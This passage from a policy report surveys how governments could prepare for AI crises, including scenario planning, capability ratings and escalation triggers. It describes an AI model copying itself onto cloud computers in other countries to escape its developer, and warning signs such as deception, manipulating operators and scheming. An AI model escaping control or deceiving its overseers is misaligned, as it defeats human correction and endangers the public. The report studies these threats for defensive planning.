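| Transformation Economy | Staff miss many near misses, because humans no longer supervise most tasks | Require AI systems to keep automatic records |
| Take-Off | The first signs appear inside the developers, and 24 hours is too slow | Make developers report, and report severe incidents at once |

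The original rule performs worst in Take-Off, the scenario where a failure would do the most harm. Extending it to developers and requiring automatic records looks more robust, because this would help in several scenarios and add relatively little burden in Slow Burn. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, raised a similar concern without using scenarios. She told ITPro that reporting was still under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services, leaving out the AI companies.

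The test doesn't use a model, so its results depend on the people who fill in the table. Another group might expect developers to hide incidents regardless of the law, and so put more money into inspectors. A workshop at least exposes that disagreement. The Canadian government held its own workshop in March 2025, a month before Britain published its first scenarios.

### The objection that scenarios require nothing

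The five scenarios contain no assigned tasks, targets for response capabilities or criteria for when the government should change course, so a department can read them all and agree that the future is uncertain without changing what it does. By contrast, the influenza scenario gave councils a number of deaths to prepare for, although that number was wrong for other diseases.

The Government Office for Science states that the 2026 edition of its scenarios is not government policy and describes them as a shared starting point that each department should adapt to its own area. Without one, the health and finance ministries might plan for incompatible futures. The 2023 edition went slightly further by naming three areas where action would help in every scenario: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and working with other countries. None of these covers what a hospital should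 do when its AI systems fail.

The objection therefore applies more to the government than to the scenario writers. The Cabinet Office could require each department to test its main emergency plans against the five scenarios and report which plans fail. It could also choose signposts that show which scenario the country is heading towards, such as AI outperforming experts on an agreed set of tasks. The office warns that more capable systems will be harder to evaluate, so that signpost could become unreliable just as Take-Off approached.

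## Planning government response capabilities for AI crises, 2024 to 2026

The British scenarios describe what AI might be like in 2030 but don't assign anyone tasks. Since 2024, researchers outside government have instead asked what officials would have to do in an AI crisis and whether they could do it. Most of these researchers have studied one or a few dangers in depth, but in August 2026 a small team published a method for covering many.

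### Studies of particular dangers

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, asked how well the US federal government could handle three emergencies:

- **Loss of control.** A company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research until its staff no longer understand the experiments.
- **Theft.** A foreign power steals the weights of a powerful AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.
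- **Biological weapons.** A company publishes a model's weights, and within months people find a cheap way around its safeguards.

The study divides the government's job into detecting a threat, passing the warning to senior officials and responding, and finds gaps in all three. An executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report the results of safety tests. But if engineers noticed a dangerous ability during ordinary work, the company did not have to tell anyone. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to call, and a senior official might not see why an AI system that is good at AI research threatens national security.

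Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained operators, inspectors inside the companies, an emergency office and drills. For loss of control, they also suggested stopping development of the system, securing its weights, and calling in AI and national security experts within the first 48 hours. For the other two emergencies they concentrated on prevention, because nobody can take back weights that have leaked. A government would still need vaccines and hospital beds, though, if someone used the model to start an outbreak.

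RAND has studied loss of control several times. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advised governments to improve the security of model weights and algorithms, and to help developers build strong safety cultures. In October 2025, RAND published an outline for a loss-of-control response plan. Mengesha and colleagues, who proposed the broader method, say the outline covers loss of control in depth but does not address other dangers.

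RAND also ran a series of exercises, each built around an acute crisis for national or economic security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee and had to recommend an American response. Repeating the scenario is useful because it can show which decisions depend on who takes part.

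Much of this advice would help more before an incident than during one. Gruetzemacher (2026) complains in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the literature focuses almost exclusively on prevention and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the impossible cases, even a good response plan would come too late, so he wants governments to invest now in limiting what an AI system could attack.

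The main gap in Britain's ability to respond to an AI crisis is legal. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary of the think tank's report. Safeguards depended heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies. The think tank wanted a planned AI bill to require companies to report serious incidents and to let ministers demand information from them, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in an emergency. The government had not introduced the bill by September 2026. TIME suggested that other countries might copy the proposed powers. They would be weaker in a country that hosts neither the developer nor its computers, because ministers there could cut off local users but might not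 be able to shut down the system.

AI can also make an ordinary crisis harder to manage. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) describes an Alan Turing Institute report on how people use AI tools after terrorist attacks to spread conspiracy theories and incite violence. The researchers found that government crisis plans could not cope with the speed and scale of this activity. They called for monitoring indicators, and for severity thresholds to help officials decide when to escalate.

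These studies give ministers several lists of recommendations but no way to compare them. Some recommendations recur, especially having a person to receive warnings and the legal power to act on them.

### Measuring a society's resilience

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed measuring how well a whole country could withstand AI risks. Their framework has three groups of indicators:

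- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make a country easier to hurt, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health.
- **Coping capacity** covers what it can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiles of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers policies that reduce the risk over the medium to long term, such as training more cybersecurity staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

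Coping capacity is the closest of these to a list of response capabilities. But its indicators often stand in for things that are hard to measure directly. For example, the framework suggests using the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a website for sharing code, to estimate how many cybersecurity professionals are available. Most programmers are not security specialists, and in a crisis those who are may be busy protecting their own employers.

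The team tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. It did not calculate an overall score, and it struggled to say whether Australia was resilient enough because it had no target level of resilience and no comparable scores for other countries. The team still found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles, the screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the government's own cybersecurity.

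For biological risks, the team found the Global Health Security Index useful because it publishes its detailed indicators. But the index had ranked Britain highly before Covid-19, and even detailed indicators cannot show whether a plan on paper would work.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use the results to set safeguards by country, for example by making a model refuse more cyber requests in countries with weak defences. This would help less against attackers who work across borders, because someone in a well-defended country could use the less restricted model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one.

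The framework leaves out loss of control because the team decided that researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure a country's capacity to deal with it. Indicators therefore work best for attacks that resemble past ones, where AI adds the least uncertainty.

### From four threats to 65 response capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues produced their pilot in a summer programme run by Arcadia Impact, with no direct funding. They wanted a method that covered several threats in some detail without needing to estimate how likely each one was. They started from the claim that defining what a government must be able to do is "tractable across a wide range of uncertain futures", while accurately assessing and comparing the risks is not.

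They chose four classes of threat: loss of control, AI-assisted biological harm, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and power concentration, in which AI gives a few people or organisations too much power. For each class they picked three axes, each with two possible values.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse; the harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or has not started to improve itself repeatedly |
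| Power concentration | The outcome is intended or unintended; the actor is or is not authorised to use AI this way; the AI acts alone or needs a human's approval |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended; authorised or unauthorised; concentrated or diffuse |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended; concentrated or diffuse; acts alone or needs approval |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations. In the biology class, one combination is intended, unauthorised and diffuse, which could be a terrorist using a model that anyone can download. Another is unintended, authorised and concentrated, which could be an accident at a government laboratory with access to a restricted model. Someone who only wrote down frightening scenarios might well include several terrorist attacks and overlook the laboratory accident.

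This method resembles the morphological analysis behind the British government's 2030 scenarios, except that the pilot's scenarios describe crises rather than whole worlds. Four classes with eight combinations each would give 32 scenarios, but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another, so the team evidently did not fill every combination. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the most severe. This suits a study of extreme risks but leaves fewer mild crises than a random selection would.

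The response capabilities also follow a formula, pairing a function with a target, as in "contain × compute", where compute means the computers that run AI. A government with this capability could quickly cut an AI system off from the machines it was using. The team took four targets from an earlier study of AI governance, added seven that an emergency response might need to act on, and arrived at 65 pairs. This is a detailed list for one technology, given that the American Target Capabilities List of 2007 covered all kinds of disaster with 37 capabilities.

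### Rating one capability

Raters judge each response capability in each scenario on five criteria. Three are gates with yes-or-no answers, and two are scales from 1 to 3.

| Criterion | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for the capability? |
| Deployable (D) | Could a generally competent government put it into use in time, without having prepared it? |
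| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could replace it? |
| Effectiveness (E) | From 1, no noticeable difference, to 3, changes the course of the crisis |
| Externalities (X) | From 1, only money and effort, to 3, severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk |

The team also rated the severity (S) of each scenario as national (1), globally catastrophic (2) or existential (3).

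The following example uses the team's procedure, but the details and ratings are invented. On Monday, an unreleased AI model copies itself onto computers rented from three British cloud companies. Its developer notices on Wednesday and tells the government. By Friday the model has copied itself onto computers in ten other countries, and a week later the copies begin to disrupt payments. The rater is judging "contain × compute".

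The rater first decides when the government would use the capability. At each point in the scenario, the rater asks whether a need has arisen, whether a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and whether the action could reach its target. On Monday there is a need, but the government doesn't know about it. On Wednesday all three answers are yes, so the rater judges the capability as if officials used it then.

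- **Applicable:** yes.
- **Effectiveness:** 3, because shutting down the rented machines on Wednesday would probably end the crisis.
- **Necessary:** yes, assuming the cloud companies would not act without an order. A rater who expected them to cooperate would answer no.
- **Externalities:** 2, because the shutdown would also interrupt hospitals and businesses that use the same machines.
- **Deployable:** no. The rater looks for the last moment before the action becomes less effective or more harmful, which here is Thursday. A government with no legal power and no list of contacts could not arrange all this in a day.

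To make the ratings easier to compare, raters assume that capabilities needed earlier in the response than the one being rated are missing, and that those needed later are present. In the example, the government cannot detect the escape itself, so it must wait for the developer to call. Once it has shut down the machines, someone can check them for remaining copies. This lets raters judge each capability separately, though a real government might lack several at once.

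### Five decision rules

The ratings become priorities when a government chooses a decision rule. Each rule sets conditions, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets them:

score = (number of scenarios that meet the conditions) ÷ (total number of scenarios)

The last column applies the rules to the escaped model, assuming the scenario is globally catastrophic (S = 2).

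| Rule | Conditions | Meaning | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Helps without severe side effects | Yes |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Changes the course of the crisis | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Helps and costs only money and effort | No |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | Helps and has no substitute | Yes |
| Worst-case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, but only in existential scenarios | No |

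The paper defines the worst-case rule in two ways. In one footnote, the rule counts scenarios with a severity of 2 or 3, but in another, which explains the published results, it counts only those with a severity of 3. The escaped model would pass under the wider definition. The team classed only seven scenarios as existential, so if there are 28 in total, no capability can score more than 25% under the narrow definition. A government that wants to insure against an engineered pandemic that kills tens of millions of people would need the wider definition.

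Some of the rules' names are also misleading. The no-regret rule does not measure regret, because it never compares options, so a capability can pass even when a much better one exists. The paper describes the load-bearing rule as minimax, but it does not calculate the largest loss. All five rules are closer to satisficing, since they count the scenarios in which a capability is good enough.

### What the pilot found

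Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and also tested whether AI language models could do the rating. Across the 28 scenarios, those 13 capabilities account for 364 of the 1,820 capability-scenario pairs. The team says it was limited by working hours, not the method, and that it does not hold the results strongly. They are best read as a demonstration of what a larger study might find.

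For 12 of the 13 capabilities, the ratings mostly indicated that a government could not improvise them in time. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, and power concentration, at 57%. It was smaller for biology, at 38%, and cyberattacks, at 36%, where governments already have institutions that can help.

Loss of control scenarios also required the most capabilities at once. Some needed up to 12 of the 13, and the response would fail if any of those were missing. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the response would have a 28% chance of success. At 95% each, it would have a 54% chance. Buying capabilities one at a time would achieve little until the set was complete. Ministers who believed these ratings might reasonably spend more on preventing loss of control than on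 responding to it.

But raters may be too quick to call a capability necessary. In the 2011 Norwegian attacks, a faster police response would have saved lives even though the street outside the government offices was still open to traffic. Real responses often work only partly, and raters cannot record partial success with a yes-or-no gate.

Mengesha and colleagues also found that most of the decision rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order. Two broad capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under almost every rule. The team concludes that if this holds in a larger study, a government could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

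The agreement is partly built into the rules. A capability that passes decisive-only or do-no-harm in a scenario also passes no-regret there, and one that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing. Four of the five rules require an effectiveness of at least 2. When the team raised this threshold to 3, the ranking changed sharply. Mobilising institutions fell to 4% (about one of 28 scenarios), while containing an AI system where it is in use ("contain × deployment") came first with 32% (about nine). Governments therefore have to choose between capabilities that help a little in many crises and ones that could end a few.

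How the team divided the list probably affected the scores as well. Mobilising institutions is a broad capability that officials need in almost every crisis. The list splits containment into four capabilities, for computers, models, deployment and infrastructure, and each is useful in fewer scenarios. A single broad containment capability would have scored at least as high as the best of the four. The Dutch risk assessment has the same problem when it gives equal weight to criteria that officials split differently.

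The four containment capabilities were the only ones that existential scenarios required and globally catastrophic ones did not, so planners might need to add only these few to prepare for the very worst cases. In the scenario "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities was necessary. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks.) Either the list lacks something important, or winning such a race creates a problem that emergency responders cannot solve.

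The team compared its crises with the British government's five scenarios for 2030. Every crisis could happen in at least two of them, sometimes in a weaker form, though very few fit Slow Burn and most fit Take-Off best. The team takes this as evidence that its crises fall within futures the government already considers possible. That helps when arguing with a sceptical department, but it does not show that any of the crises is likely.

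### Are response capabilities easier to judge than likelihoods?

The pilot depends on the claim that officials can define response capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risks. The claim is most convincing for the list of capabilities. Once officials imagine a model escaping onto rented computers, they can quickly see that someone has to detect it, a department has to take charge, and someone needs the legal power to shut the machines down. People could write much the same list whether they put the chance of that event at 0.1% or 10%.

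Judging whether a capability is deployable is harder, but officials can at least test it, whereas no exercise could measure the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. For example, they can telephone three cloud companies on a Sunday night and time how long it takes to reach someone who can switch off a server. The pilot's raters did no such tests, and they judged a "generally competent" government rather than a real one. The team says each country would need a separate audit of the capabilities it has.

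Effectiveness is the weakest part of the claim. Whether cutting off computers would stop an escaped AI system depends on how quickly it can copy itself, whether it can hide, and whether it can persuade people to help it. Experts disagree about what future models will be able to do for the same reasons they disagree about the likelihood of disaster. An exercise can show that officials can send the order in an hour, but not that the order would work against a system more capable than any today.

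Mengesha and colleagues accept that these ratings are "informed guesses" wherever a state has never acted. They recommend asking experts to write down their reasons before giving scores, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also suggest that AI models could do some of the rating in a larger study, once researchers have checked the models' answers against experts' judgements. That check matters most where a state has never acted, but it will also be hardest there, because there is no correct answer for the experts to know.

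The method avoids the serious difficulty of estimating how likely a crisis is, because experts guess at effectiveness assuming the crisis has already happened. They may therefore disagree less about effectiveness than about the overall risk. Nobody has yet tested this, but a larger study could do so by asking the same panel both questions.

### Hidden weights, missing costs

Leaving out likelihoods gives every scenario equal weight, which is not a neutral choice. Suppose the collection has seven scenarios in each of the four classes. A capability that helps in all seven loss-of-control scenarios and nowhere else scores 25%, while one that helps in three scenarios of every class scores 43%. A government using these scores would choose the second. But if ministers thought loss of control deserved half the total weight, the first would score 50% and the second would still score 43%.

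The team acknowledges that without explicit weights, the make-up of the collection acts as the weighting. It replies that adding weights would bring back the predictions the method is meant to avoid. A government could avoid choosing one set of weights by working out how much weight on loss of control would change its decision. In this example the threshold is 43%, so ministers only have to judge whether loss of control deserves more or less than that.

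The scores also do not account for cost. A capability that helps in 60% of scenarios for £200 million is not obviously better than one that helps in 30% for £5 million. For this reason, Paul Davis, whose work for the Pentagon the team cites, insisted on comparing options within a budget. Mengesha and colleagues describe their result as an ordering, not a way to allocate resources, and say that trading one class of threat against another requires a further judgement.

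They also worried that publishing a list of gaps might help an attacker. They answer that every scenario comes from published sources, that the list describes government functions and not methods of attack, and that a capable adversary could work out the gaps anyway. This is a reasonable defence of a general list, but it would be less reasonable for an audit showing that a particular country needs three days to shut down a data centre.

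### When to act

The pilot does not cover when a government should build or use a capability. The team says it omitted this deliberately and calls the omission "a real limit". Other researchers have proposed triggers for these decisions.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give officials eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The possible outcomes are to escalate it, to alert other countries, or to discard it. Three events lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

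- an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- someone or something takes a model's weights out of the developer's control
- the developer loses control of the system

Otherwise, an incident escalates if it is severe enough and spreads across borders. A near miss that reveals a wider danger triggers an alert. Under these criteria, the escaped model in the earlier example would count as an international emergency on Wednesday, more than a week before it did any damage.

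Triggers like these are easier to agree on than a forecast because they refer to things that have happened, but officials still have to find out that they happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception, the manipulation of human operators, and scheming, which means pursuing other goals while appearing to behave as intended. The better an AI system is at scheming, the harder its scheming is to detect. Planners who track sea level do not have to deal with such deliberate concealment.

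### If-then commitments and the state's part

AI developers already use triggers of their own. In an if-then commitment, a company decides in advance to take certain measures, such as tightening security or delaying release, if its AI model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. The company does not have to predict when that will happen, because it uses tests to detect when the model has reached that level.

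Mengesha and colleagues summarise the well-known weaknesses of these commitments. Companies set different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Competition also discourages restraint. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. A government cannot base its plans on a promise that depends on what other companies do, although the condition may make sense for a company that fears losing its lead to a less careful competitor.

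A company's commitments cover only its own actions, even if it keeps them perfectly. A developer that discovers its model can help design a biological weapon can restrict the model, but it cannot warn hospitals, search for people who have already used the model, or order another company to stop. New reporting laws have a similar gap. California has required large developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws rely on someone in government being able to work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage.

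A government could write its half of the commitment as a plan that sets out who will act and by when. For example, if a developer or cloud company reports that an AI model is running on computers its developer does not control, a named official would call the cloud companies within an hour, and a minister would decide within three hours whether to order a shutdown. Wasil and colleagues suggested plans of this kind in 2024, with flowcharts and contact details for the people involved. To write such a plan, a department has to find out whether it has the legal power to order a shutdown.

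Officials can also check such a plan against the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For each, they could establish who noticed first, when officials heard about it, and what they could lawfully have done that day. A few cases like these might reveal a missing legal power or an emergency contact who doesn't answer. Officials would learn much less from them about how a shutdown order would work against an AI system that was spreading faster or doing far more damage.

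Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with two inexpensive steps, one of which is to choose a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis. In Britain, the obvious place to do this is the National Capabilities Assessment. The team considers it the only current route for planning against acute AI emergencies, since the risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. The team found no body responsible for working out which response capabilities AI requires across departments. The Cabinet Office's new work on incidents involving AI agents, announced in October 2026, could settle which body should do this.

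The other step is to check who in government already knows and trusts their counterparts at AI developers, software suppliers and foreign regulators. The team cites research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007 to 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In all three, governments built these networks during the crisis. An AI system that can copy itself to ten countries in about two days would leave them very little time to do that.
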